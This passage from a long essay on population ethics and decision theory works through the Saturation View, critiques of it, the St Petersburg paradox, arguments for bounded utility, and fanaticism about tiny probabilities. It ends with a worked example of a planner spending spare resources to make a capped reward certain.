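One unit of resources yields a reward of 1,000 from the stimulus, 1.5 from the rich experience and 1 from the ordinary one. A kind that receives s units of resources therefore scores s/(s + k), where k is the amount that brings it halfway to its limit. For the stimulus k is 1, for the rich experience 667 and for the ordinary one 1,000. A further sliver of resources adds to the score at the rate k/(s + k)². At the best split this rate is the same for every kind that receives anything, which means that

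s = M√k − k,

with the same number M for all three. The amounts add up to 1,000 when M is about 45.6.

The stimulus then gets about 4.5% of the budget, the rich experience 51% and the ordinary one 44%. One unit takes the stimulus halfway to its limit and 45 units take it to 98%, so the planner gains almost nothing by allocating more to it. No curve applied to single experiences could produce a mixture like this.

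Suppose an engineer makes 20 versions of the stimulus, each as intense as the original and needing the same resources to produce, but with a different background colour. If the planner counts each version as a separate kind, each gets about 34 units, and together they take 67% of the budget. With 28 versions, the ordinary experience gets nothing, and with 41, the rich one gets nothing either.

Defining the kinds too broadly also causes harm. If the planner treats the stimulus and the rich experience as one kind, the stimulus provides that kind's reward using far fewer resources, so the rich experience disappears.

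| How the planner divides the experiences | Stimulus | Rich | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate kinds | 4.5% | 51% | 44% |
| 20 versions of the stimulus as separate kinds | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Stimulus and rich experience as one kind | 6% | 0% | 94% |

The scheme now depends on how the planner tells kinds apart and on how much of each kind it takes to approach the limit. If T/(T + K) replaces T/(T + 1,000), the planner spends the whole budget on the stimulus once K is above about 40,000, because even the last unit spent on the stimulus then adds more than the first unit spent on anything else.

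Forethought's draft recommends "soft saturation", which keeps the curve close to a straight line until near-copies are extremely numerous. In one of its examples, a type of experience needs trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to get more than halfway to its limit. MacAskill counts this as a merit, because the view then agrees with ordinary addition in familiar cases. But that agreement is also a problem, because under ordinary addition everything goes to the stimulus. A limit that distant might have no effect on a civilisation that fills a single planet, even if it restrained one spread over many galaxies.

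### Telling kinds apart

MacAskill deals with the 20 versions by having similar types share a limit. The 20 background colours are very close together on the map, so their rewards all add to the same intensity and the stimulus goes back to 4.5%. Relabelling doesn't help the engineer either, because the value a region can hold depends on its size and on C(s), and dividing the region into 20 pieces changes neither.

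In its replies, Forethought contrasts this with "Unification", the claim that two exactly identical experiences are one experience. If Unification is true and value is simply added up, an exact copy adds nothing, but a copy with one altered shade adds its full value. The best future would then contain a huge number of lives that differ only in trivial details, which is close to the monoculture MacAskill wanted to avoid. On the Saturation View, the first exact copy and the first near-copy each add almost as much as the original did, and later ones gradually add less.

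An engineer who knew this rule would look for nontrivial variations, perhaps by pairing the same easily produced intensity with a tune, a mountain landscape or a feeling of triumph. Whether these count as three kinds or one depends on the distances between them on the map. MacAskill leaves open whether those distances correspond to anything outside ethics, but by default he treats similarity as evaluative. The map is meant to represent "variety worth having", as determined by considered moral judgement.

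This formula gives the right answer about the engineer's variations if the planner already knows how different they are. A planner may place three variations close together as versions of one empty thrill, or far apart as distinct joys, and the formula works equally well with either choice. It is still useful because, once the distances are fixed, it determines how much of each experience to produce and stops the planner from treating two experiences as alike in one decision and different in the next.

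Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theorist draws the map, calibrates it to his own intuitions and then gets the results he wants. It also warns that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Its deeper objection, taken from John Stuart Mill, is that people discover which lives are worth living by trying them, so nobody can fill in the map beforehand. The charge about intuitions is accurate, as MacAskill acknowledges, but intuitions shape every theory of population ethics somewhere. The warning about targets is more damaging. A planner might keep up with the engineer by inspecting each new variation and moving it on the map, but not if the map has to be fixed in advance. Livermore, who reached a similar view by a different route, also lists the choice of a diversity metric among the questions his theory raises.

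Some critics think there are too many distinct experiences for any limit to matter. One commenter on Forethought's replies suggests that the number of morally distinct experiences might be proportional to 2 to the power of the number of neurons. A world of 10²⁰ barely worthwhile lives, all sufficiently different, could then outrank one with 10⁷ excellent lives. According to a comment on Forethought's announcement of the view, there may be no end of distinct experiences, good or bad, if computations can have experiences and there is always a more complicated computation to build. Beings could then have lives that are each unlike any other and in which joys and agonies almost cancel out. The values of these lives would simply add up, and enough of them would outweigh any number of excellent lives.

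The formula can handle a very large number of types of experience. Two experiences that differ in the state of one neuron lie close together on the map and share nearly all of their limit, so a crowded region holds no more value than its size allows. The total of C(s) over the whole map is also assumed to be finite, which keeps a world's value bounded even if there are infinitely many types. Someone who thinks that complex minds keep adding new regions to the map will reject this assumption, and neither side has a way to measure the map's size.

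To argue against worlds of faint pleasures, MacAskill must also assume what he calls low-welfare confinement, which is that barely good experiences, however many there are, can't add up to as much value as better ones can. Lammens, commenting on Forethought's forum post, calls this an ad hoc patch, since faint lives might well be more diverse than excellent ones. MacAskill's most direct defence is that our revulsion at a world of nothing but faint pleasures shows that its variety isn't worth much. A second defence is better because it doesn't presuppose the conclusion. It holds that some experiences, such as creative insights, can't be barely pleasant in the way a bicycle ride can.

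MacAskill also argues that barely good welfare levels cover a tiny part of the whole range, so they should contain a tiny share of the variety. This is hard to reconcile with his rule that an experience's welfare is not part of its type. Even if these defences work for single experiences, a whole life can mix ecstasy and agony and be barely good overall. MacAskill accepts that, when experiences are the units, enough of these "rollercoaster" lives can be better than a population of excellent ones, but he doesn't find this repugnant.

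### Who benefits from variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some particular person's life worse and nobody's better. In the three-person version, two people get 98 and 99 when each could have had 100, and the more varied universe that results may not benefit either of them.

In Forethought's replies, MacAskill says his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about anyone being better off. He adds that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or the natural environment beyond what they do for people. Accepting the objection therefore means denying such value, which many welfarists will gladly do. Livermore's comparison with equality may persuade them more, because many people who care only about welfare also care how it is distributed. The same objection applies to equality whenever a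 society achieves it by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

MacAskill's other reply compares a varied universe to a varied life. Someone who chooses a varied life makes some of its moments less good than the best available, and it would be strange to object to the life for that reason. If the boundaries between persons have no deep moral importance, the same reasoning should apply to people in a varied universe whose experiences fall short of the best available. The difficulty is that a life can go well as a whole for the person living it, but no one lives the whole universe. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, we might all be living one life, though he says he wouldn't rely too heavily on the metaphysics. The analogy will mainly persuade people who already doubt that the separateness of persons matters.

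One commenter on Forethought's replies raises a similar objection from the point of view of the person who has the repeated joy. The commenter imagines having a wonderful experience and then hearing that it doesn't count because a clone had the same one last week. They would answer that the experience was good, that they know this from having had it, and that nobody can take that away. A defender of the Saturation View can agree with nearly all of this. On that view, the joy is still just as good for the person who has it, but repeating it improves the world by less.

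That distinction matters less once a planner allocates resources. Under T/(T + 1,000), a joy of 10 adds about 0.01 if it is the first of its kind, but only about a millionth as much if that kind already totals a million. A planner who can help only one of two existing people would therefore tend to favour the one whose joys are rarer. MacAskill writes in Forethought's draft that if whole lives are the units, the view implies that we should help people with very unusual lives ahead of worse-off people with ordinary lives. This is a major reason why he prefers to count experiences. Counting experiences should weaken the bias, since someone with an ordinary life can still have uncommon experiences, but it doesn't remove it.

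Tobias Häberli, commenting on Forethought's forum post, adds that the discount can depend on facts we probably can't find out, such as whether distant aliens have had similar joys. MacAskill's defence is that lives whose experiences lie far from ours on the map don't affect the discount, so the Egyptology objection applies only to lives much like the ones we might create. If trillions of replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks it would be quite natural to take that into account. Häberli isn't satisfied, because many objections in population ethics, including the Repugnant Conclusion, depend on enormous numbers, and defenders of a view that relies on those objections have to answer similar objections to their own view.

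An infinite universe is an extreme case of the same problem. Every place on the map might already have infinite intensity, and on the simplest version of the view, no good deed would then improve the world. MacAskill's preferred fix is to count each new joy as an infinitely small improvement.

### Cheap suffering

Forethought's draft sets out three options for dealing with suffering.

A planner can apply the curve only to good experiences and add up the bad ones, so that every victim counts in full. But because this limits the total value of good experiences and not the total harm of bad ones, enough suffering can outweigh any amount of good. Suppose a unit of pain subtracts 0.001, about as much as the first unit of a new joy adds. The three kinds of joy in the example can never have a combined score above 3, so 3,000 units of pain outweigh any quantity of all three. A planner would also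 have to prioritize avoiding even a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome over almost anything else, which is the fanaticism the view was supposed to prevent. And however much extreme suffering a world contains, it ranks above some world of blissful lives plus a great many very slightly bad ones.

The other two options put a lower limit on value, either the same size as the upper limit or larger. If the lower limit is larger, a big and diverse enough population of sufferers outweighs any possible population of good lives. MacAskill isn't sure whether that is a fault.

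Under both of these options, adding more suffering barely lowers the score once there is already a lot of it. Suppose one kind of suffering already totals a billion units and follows the curve T/(T + 1,000). Adding another million units lowers the world's score by about a billionth. A mild pleasure worth 1, if it is the first of its kind, raises the score by about a thousandth. The planner should therefore accept a million more units of suffering in exchange for one mild pleasure, even though each new victim suffers just as much as the earlier ones did. If the limit on suffering were a thousand times larger, the loss would still be only a millionth.

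One commenter on Forethought's replies infers that the view would make factory farming less bad than many people assume, because the animals suffer in similar ways. MacAskill's general remedy is to make the lower limit astronomical and the saturation soft, so that additional suffering counts for little only among enormous numbers of near-copies. This probably answers the objection about factory farming. But a planner who wants joys to saturate early, so that a cheap stimulus can't take over a modest budget, would need very different limits for joy and suffering.

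Capping each kind of experience separately also implies that variety makes suffering worse. MacAskill imagines Diverse Hell, where each victim undergoes a different torture, and Uniform Hell, where everyone is a copy of the worst-off victim in Diverse Hell. He leans towards thinking Diverse Hell is worse, but not firmly. Dante's hell has many different torments, though partly to fit the sins, while Sisyphus's punishment is frightening partly because it repeats. Another commenter on Forethought's forum post, JKM, would choose a slightly milder torture throughout over alternating it with the worst possible one, and suspects that people praise variety because they have so often found it pleasant.

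Forethought's replies suggest treating all suffering as a single type, so that a hell with many kinds of suffering is no worse than a hell with one kind and the same total. That seems closer to what most people would say about torture. But if the planner also keeps a lower limit on how much suffering can count against an outcome, all kinds of suffering share that limit. Once the total is at or near it, adding a new form of torture counts for as little as adding more of an old one.

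MacAskill's main defence is that any view that limits how low the score can go has an equally bad implication if the planner maximises expected value. Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains an enormous amount of suffering. A certain policy will create one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If there is enough suffering already, the trillion extra lives lower the score by less than the one good life would raise it in an empty universe, so on such a view the planner should adopt the policy. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers another bounded theory, but total utilitarians can ignore it, because on their view a trillion more sufferers always count in full. Cosmos Institute sees problems with both capped and uncapped suffering, and takes them as evidence that no change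 of formula will make it possible to rank populations by calculation.

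## What do the arguments over bounded utility in decision theory show?

MacAskill's point about the trillion sufferers concerns a choice under risk, and decision theorists have argued for three centuries about whether utility should be limited in such choices. If utility, in the sense that governs risky choices, has no upper limit, tiny chances of enormous prizes can dominate an agent's decisions, much as a cheap intense state dominates a planner's budget. An upper limit might seem to solve both problems.

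### A game with no fair price

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars, so $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second and $8 on the third. Weighted by their probabilities, the prizes add up to

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which passes every finite number. A player who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay any fee to play once, although three times in four she will win $4 or less.

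The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the puzzle to a letter of 1713, in which Nicolaus Bernoulli described a version with a die. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin, with prizes of 1, 2, 4 coins and so on (half those in the modern game), and offered two solutions. One was a hard cap. He thought a sensible person would get no more pleasure from a gigantic prize than from "10 or 20 million coins". With a cap of 10 million, the first 24 tosses contribute half a coin each and all later tosses together contribute about 0.6, so the game is worth about 12.6 coins. Doubling the cap to 20 million raises this only to about 13.1, so the game's value depends little on exactly where the cap is set.

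His other solution was to value money by its square root. The expected value of the square root is

½√1 + ¼√2 + ⅛√4 + … ≈ 1.71.

The Encyclopedia gives this expected utility as 2.9 rather than 1.71. But 2.9, the square of 1.71, is the number of guaranteed coins that would be as good as playing the game.

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published a similar idea in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name. He assumed that the utility of wealth is its logarithm. On that assumption, the original game is worth a guaranteed $4 to a player with no other money.

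Cramer's cap and Bernoulli's logarithm both give this game a modest price, but in 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the paradox back for the logarithm. Another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example where the prize for heads on toss n is a 1 followed by 2ⁿ zeros. The prizes are $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on, their logarithms to base 10 are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …. Prizes of 4ⁿ do the same for the square root. In general, if utility has no upper limit, then for each n there is a prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. If utility is x/(x + k), every prize has a utility below 1, so no game can have an expected utility above 1.

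Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, since no bank could cover the prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests paying the winner with time in Nozick's experience machine instead, so that heads on toss n earns a pleasure worth 2ⁿ units of utility. If the best experience the machine could produce were worth 2²⁰ units, or about a million, the game would be worth 21 units. But the prizes could be extra years or extra lives, which may have no such ceiling. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson add that the game's expected utility is infinite again for a player who gives even a tiny probability to there being no ceiling.

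### Must a rational agent's utility have a limit?

Kenneth Arrow thought the need to avoid the paradox was itself a reason to assume bounded utility. Leonard Savage's axioms provide an argument that doesn't start from the paradox. Savage considered preferences among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. He showed that anyone whose preferences obey his axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility. Peter Fishburn proved in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* that the axioms also imply that utility is bounded, and he attributed the essence of the proof to Savage.

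Two of the axioms are enough to see why. One is the sure-thing principle, which implies that an act gets better if its outcome improves in some states with positive probability and stays the same in all others. The other is, roughly, that if act F is better than every possible outcome of act G, then F is at least as good as G.

Suppose utility has no limit, and let F be a St Petersburg game in which the prize is 2ⁿ units of utility if heads first comes up on toss n. F is better than any of its own prizes, because for every n, the first n tosses alone have an expected utility of n. Let G be the same game with a slightly larger prize for heads on the first toss. By the sure-thing principle, G is better than F. But F is also better than every prize in G, so F is at least as good as G. These conclusions contradict each other, so utility must have a limit.

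This argument works only if the axioms cover acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. A defender of unbounded utility can avoid the contradiction by restricting the axioms to acts with finitely many outcomes, but the restricted theory doesn't cover the St Petersburg game. *Utility need not be bounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the less drastic approach of proposing new axioms that yield probabilities and utilities by Savage's method and allow acts and outcomes of unbounded utility.

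The Encyclopedia also derives a bound from continuity, an axiom that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. If C had infinite utility, any gamble with a chance of C would be better than B, so no outcome can have infinite utility. But that doesn't set an upper limit, because utilities could run 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, all of them finite. Continuity gives a bound only if it also applies to gambles like the St Petersburg game, whose expected utility is infinite although every prize has finite utility.

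Vann McGee's *An airtight Dutch book* (1999) tries to show that unbounded utility leads to certain loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. In the retelling by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, 2003), Bill values each dollar equally, and a stranger offers him bets on when a fair coin will first land tails.

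| Bet | Bill loses | Bill wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if it comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if it comes on toss 1 | $9 if it comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if it comes on toss 2 | $21 if it comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if it comes on toss 3 | $45 if it comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

The series continues forever, and each bet has a positive expected gain. If Bill takes them all and tails first comes up on toss 1, he wins $3 and loses $4. If it first comes up on toss 3, he wins $21 and loses $22. He always ends up a dollar poorer, even though the expected gains in the last column add up to $2. A comment on *Trust in Bayes* attributes the problem to the fact that, when utility is unbounded, the expected value of an infinite sum can differ from the sum of the expected values.

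With a limit on utility, Bill no longer accepts every bet in the series. Suppose no win can be worth more than 1,000 to him. Bet 9 would cost him $766 if tails first came on toss 8 and pay $1,533 if it first came on toss 9. Because he values that win at only 1,000, his expected gain is about −1, and he refuses the bet. He then keeps his $765 from bet 8 if tails first comes on toss 8, so he is no longer certain to lose.

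Arntzenius and colleagues regard bounding utility as a last resort. They compare Bill to Eve, whom Satan offers an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve can eat any finite number of pieces without penalty, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Taking each piece is better than leaving it, whatever she does about the others, yet taking them all is a disaster. They conclude that rationality doesn't require someone facing infinitely many choices to take every option that is better on its own. If Bill must decide on all the bets at once, he can choose a good finite set. If he must decide one at a time and can't commit in advance, he may lose money, but they blame this on his inability to commit, not on his preferences. Eve's case supports them because it involves only one apple, so the trouble can arise even when utility is bounded.

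That reply depends on there being infinitely many choices. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) describes a case with only two. Lin values money the way Bill does and owns ticket A for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers to swap it for ticket B, for a separate but identical game, and to add $100. The trip to make the swap costs $50, and Lin decides to go. When she arrives, she learns that the coin for B has already been tossed and that ticket B is worth $16. Ticket A, whose coin has not been tossed, is worth more to her than any finite sum, including $116, so she keeps it and goes home. Every possible result for B was finite, so she would have turned back whatever she learned, and lost $50 that she could have kept by staying at home.

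Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to some question, and better given at least one, then the first option is better before the answer is known. Savage's sure-thing principle covers questions with finitely many answers, and Russell and Isaacs extend it to questions with countably many. Preferences with a bounded utility obey the extended principle.

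A defender of unbounded utility can say that each of Lin's two decisions is rational, and that the earlier and later Lin are like two players who each act sensibly but do badly together. Russell and Isaacs answer that the same defence would excuse violations of Savage's finite principle. A defender who accepts this defence therefore gives up one of the best reasons for maximising expected utility.

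Russell and Isaacs's principle rules out an endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from some baseline. They don't conclude that utility has to be a bounded number, because the principle still allows infinite differences in value. For example, someone may regard a trip to the aquarium as infinitely better than a trip to the park, and so prefer any chance of the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park. Representing these preferences takes a pair of numbers for each outcome, with the aquarium numbers compared first and then the park numbers.

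They end the paper unsure whether to accept the principle, because it also rules out preferences that seem reasonable. Suppose Methuselah says he would give up a certain dollar for any chance above zero of living longer, provided the chance was of enough extra years. If no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar, his utility must be unbounded. McGee himself found bounds hard to believe. He argued that if utility is bounded, then for some date in the far future, we should give up a thousand years of bliss starting on that date for a Snickers bar today. His argument assumes that the Snickers bar adds the same utility however much happiness is still to come, which a person with bounded utility could deny.

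### Fifty thousand good deals

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that rejecting both bounded and unbounded utility also has unwelcome consequences. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years that works with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but it works with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one chance in 10²¹, and you die that night.

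Beckstead and Thomas use the case to set out three options. On a reckless theory, any sure payoff, however good, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite payoff. On a timid theory, in some cases no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must violate transitivity. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough prize can always justify the next small drop in probability. A finite number of such trades leads from a sure payoff to a very improbable one, and transitivity then makes the last gamble better than the sure payoff.

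An agent who maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility is unbounded and timid if its utility is bounded. The table shows where each of four agents stops trading if it swaps its ticket only for one with higher expected utility.

| Utility of x years | Trades accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | All 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Below 1 in 10²¹ |
| √x | All 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Below 1 in 10²¹ |
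| ln(1 + x) | 999 | 10⁹⁹⁹ | 37% |
| x/(x + 100) | 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% |

Logarithmic utility stops these trades, but the devil can restart them by offering larger prizes, as Menger did. If each ticket after the second squares the number of years, the logarithm doubles each time, and the agent keeps trading.

The saturating function stops the trades for good. An agent with x years accepts ten times as many at 0.999 times the probability if

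0.999 × 10x/(10x + 100) > x/(x + 100),

which simplifies to x < 89,900. She therefore accepts the trade from 10,000 years to 100,000 and refuses the next. Her utility if the ticket works is now 100,000/100,100, or about 0.999001. Since the utility of any number of years is less than 1, cutting the probability by 0.1% leaves every possible replacement worth less than 0.999 on the same scale. She would refuse 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years at that small extra risk, and anything larger.

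This can look reasonable to someone who already has nearly everything she wants, but the same function makes the agent extremely cautious in ordinary gambles. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happiness on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happiness on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, the agent takes the first toss to avoid risking the extra second of misery. With x/(x + 100), this happens if the smaller prize is a trillion years. Increasing that prize to 10⁸⁰ years adds about 10⁻¹⁰ to utility, while the extra second of misery subtracts about three times as much if it is as bad as the first second of happiness is good.

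Beckstead and Thomas answer a possible defence of timidity, that even a slight drop in the chance of an enormous payoff is a serious loss. They start with a prospect that is already unlikely, a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose an engineer changes the rescue mechanism so that, if the chance comes up, it saves 10,000 lives with probability 99% and 999 lives otherwise. This is surely an improvement. A second change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 9.9% and nobody otherwise. If each change was an improvement, the last prospect is better than the first, but a timid theory can imply that it isn't.

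Timid theories also make a choice depend on remote lives that it can't affect, which is the Egyptology objection again. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) uses this dependence, and a chain of small trades much like the devil's, to argue for fanaticism. (Beckstead and Thomas note that his "fanaticism" is nearly the same as their recklessness.) Wilkinson argues that it is odd to prefer a tiny chance of a vast good to a guaranteed one, but that the alternatives are harder to accept.

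We also have some reason to distrust the intuition against long shots. Russell and Isaacs mention an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another group would pay to save 2,000. If people hardly notice a tenfold difference in birds, their reaction to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years is unlikely to reflect the size of that number. This weakens the intuition, but it doesn't give us a reason to take the last ticket.

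Bounded utility can still favor a policy that helps only in a very unlikely case. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe a wonderful past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that utility is T/(T + 1,000), where T is total value, and that T is now a billion if the historians are right and zero if they are wrong. One policy adds 1,000 units of value if the historians are right, which raises utility by about a trillionth. Another adds ten units only if they are wrong, which raises utility by about 0.01. The second policy has higher expected utility even if the chance of a conspiracy is one in a billion.

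Recklessness has its own problems, and they don't depend on expected utility theory. A reckless agent must prefer a one-half chance of some payoff x₁ to a modest sure payoff, a one-quarter chance of some x₂ to x₁ for sure, a one-eighth chance of some x₃ to x₂ for sure, and so on. If an option is at least as good as another whenever it turns out at least as well no matter what happens, then a gamble that gives each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is better than every one of its own prizes. If a prospect is also better than a second prospect whenever it is better than every possible outcome of the second, the gamble is better than itself, which is impossible. So a reckless agent must reject at least one of these two plausible principles.

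A reckless agent would also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, such as Pascal's heaven, to any certain finite payoff. She already prefers the same chance of some larger finite payoff to the certain one, and an infinite payoff is better still. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, but they don't find either of the other two options easy to accept.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes their paradox as a reason to stop relying on formal decision theory when values are huge. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he argues that people can sometimes violate the theory without being irrational. This view is attractive to someone deciding whether to take the devil's tickets. It is less useful to a planner who must compare huge numbers of experiences, or to anyone who has to specify a machine's objective in advance.

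### Ignoring small chances

The main alternative to bounding utility is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777, Buffon proposed ignoring any chance of 1 in 10,000 or less. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying within the next day, although mortality tables put the odds against it at 10,189 to 1. In the St Petersburg game, this threshold excludes every prize from the fourteenth toss on, leaving 13 prizes with a total expected value of $13.

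A fixed threshold can exclude every possible outcome. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so a person who ignored all outcomes that unlikely would have nothing left to consider. Nicholas Smith therefore lets the threshold vary from one decision to another. But he argues only that a rational person may ignore probabilities below it, not that they must, so his rule still permits paying a fortune for the St Petersburg game.

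Beckstead and Thomas formulate a version that avoids the problem with the cards. It ranks the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, up to a threshold probability, except to break ties. It gives sensible results for coin tosses, where a bounded utility can be absurdly cautious, but strange results near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize beats any sure good, but a chance just below 0.00001 doesn't, however large the prize.

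Lara Buchak's theory gives small probabilities less weight without ignoring them. If the weight of a probability is its square, a chance of one in a thousand counts as one in a million. But a prize worth a million times as much as a sure alternative offsets this, so the theory is still reckless if utility is unbounded.

The blog post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests discounting small changes in probability as well as small probabilities. Someone who ignored every 0.1% drop would accept each of the devil's trades, since each one multiplies the years by ten and seems to leave the probability unchanged. But if the same person compared the last ticket directly with the first, they would ignore the last ticket's tiny chance of success and prefer the first. The discount therefore makes preferences intransitive unless some further rule stops the trades.

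### What a bound on utility leaves open

Cheap intense states can dominate even when outcomes are certain. Suppose a planner adds up raw rewards to get a total T and maximises the expected value of T/(T + 1,000). This utility is bounded, so no St Petersburg game has infinite value, McGee's bets no longer guarantee a loss, and the planner refuses the devil's later trades. Spending the whole budget on ordinary experiences gives a utility of 0.5, on rich ones 0.6 and on the stimulus 0.999. The planner still chooses the stimulus, because applying an increasing function to the total never changes the ranking of certain outcomes.

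The arguments for bounded utility don't require the planner to choose differently. Any ranking of sure outcomes by a single number can also be expressed with a bounded number, for instance by taking the arctangent. The theorems restrict how quickly utility may grow when outcomes are uncertain, and the planner can meet that restriction while ranking worlds by total pleasure, the number of friendships or almost anything else. Russell and Isaacs's broader theory likewise allows a person to value any friendship above any amount of the stimulus, or the reverse.

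A cap on each experience has the opposite weakness, because the total is still unbounded if there is no limit on the number of experiences. Suppose each experience can count for at most 30. A planner who could have 1,500 for certain would prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion copies of the stimulus, because the expected capped total of that gamble is 30,000. The planner is as reckless as before and still spends the ordinary budget on the stimulus.

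Capping each kind of experience can address both problems. If each of the three kinds has a limit of 1, as before, the combined score stays below 3, so no improbable payoff can have an enormous expected score, and the planner still spreads resources among the kinds. Forethought presents the Saturation View partly as an answer to what it calls Extreme Fanaticism. On the total view, a gamble with a 99.99999% chance of a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering is better than a guaranteed billion galaxies of bliss, if the remaining chance leads to something good enough. The overall limit rules out that gamble, but decision theory doesn't determine how to divide experiences into kinds.

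The debate matters more directly when nobody knows whether the stimulus feels like anything. The table shows how likely the untested stimulus must be to work before the planner gambles on it instead of taking the sure 1,500 from rich experiences in the earlier example.

| Total if the stimulus works | Plain total | ln(1 + T) | T/(T + 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.15% | 53% | 60% |
| 10¹² | 1.5 in a billion | 26% | 60% |
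| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1.5 in 10⁹⁷ | 3.2% | 60% |

With a plain total, an inventor can win over the planner by claiming a larger total, even if the evidence is no better. The logarithm makes this harder, and the bounded function prevents it, because the probability must always be above 60%. (A planner close to the limit has little left to gain except greater certainty, which can absorb resources too.)

For suffering, a bound encourages gambling. Suppose S units of suffering lower utility by S/(S + 1,000). A certain 10,000 units then lowers utility by about 0.909, while a 90% chance of a billion units and a 10% chance of none lowers expected utility by about 0.900. The planner should therefore choose the gamble, although its expected suffering is 900 million units. Beckstead and Thomas find lower limits on value especially implausible, since extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. Without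 a lower limit, however, the planner returns to fanaticism about disasters, which Russell defines alongside fanaticism about enormous goods in *On two arguments for fanaticism*.

A planner who is only fairly sure that value is bounded may still be swayed by long shots. Suppose she gives 99% credence to a bounded theory and 1% to the plain sum, puts them on a common scale and maximises expected value across the two. The bounded theory can add only a limited amount to an option's expected value, but 1% of an unbounded total can be arbitrarily large. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on this approach to moral uncertainty, any credence in a reckless theory makes the agent reckless.

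## Does a bounded objective only turn effort toward reaching the cap with certainty?

Suppose a planner with the usual 1,000 units of resources counts every total above 1,500 as 1,500. Rich experiences reach this cap only by using the whole budget, while the stimulus reaches it with 1.5 units (allowing half a copy). If both are certain to work, the two plans tie. A planner who picks the stimulus has 998.5 units left over and can't improve the score by spending them.

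If the stimulus might fail, the agent can use the spare units to guard against that failure. This leads to the objection that a cap only shifts the gaming, because an agent that can't get more reward may use just as many units to secure the reward it has.

### Paying for certainty

Suppose reaching the cap is worth 1, and each 1.5-unit attempt at the stimulus works with probability 0.9, independently of the others. One success is enough to reach the cap. The chance that all n attempts fail is 0.1ⁿ, so the expected score after n attempts is 1 − 0.1ⁿ.

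| Attempts | Units used | Chance of reaching the cap | Added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 666 | 999 | 1 − 10⁻⁶⁶⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁶⁶ |

The last column never reaches zero, so a planner with no other use for resources makes all 666 attempts the budget allows. This assumes the planner can't tell for certain whether an attempt has worked; otherwise it would stop at the first success.

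Now charge the planner a price of λ for each unit of resources, and let each attempt use c units and work with probability p. After n attempts, another one matters only if all the earlier ones failed, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It therefore adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected score and costs λc, and the planner should make it only if

p(1 − p)ⁿ > λc.

Taking logarithms, the planner stops at the first whole number n that is at least

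ln(p/λc) / ln(1/(1 − p)).

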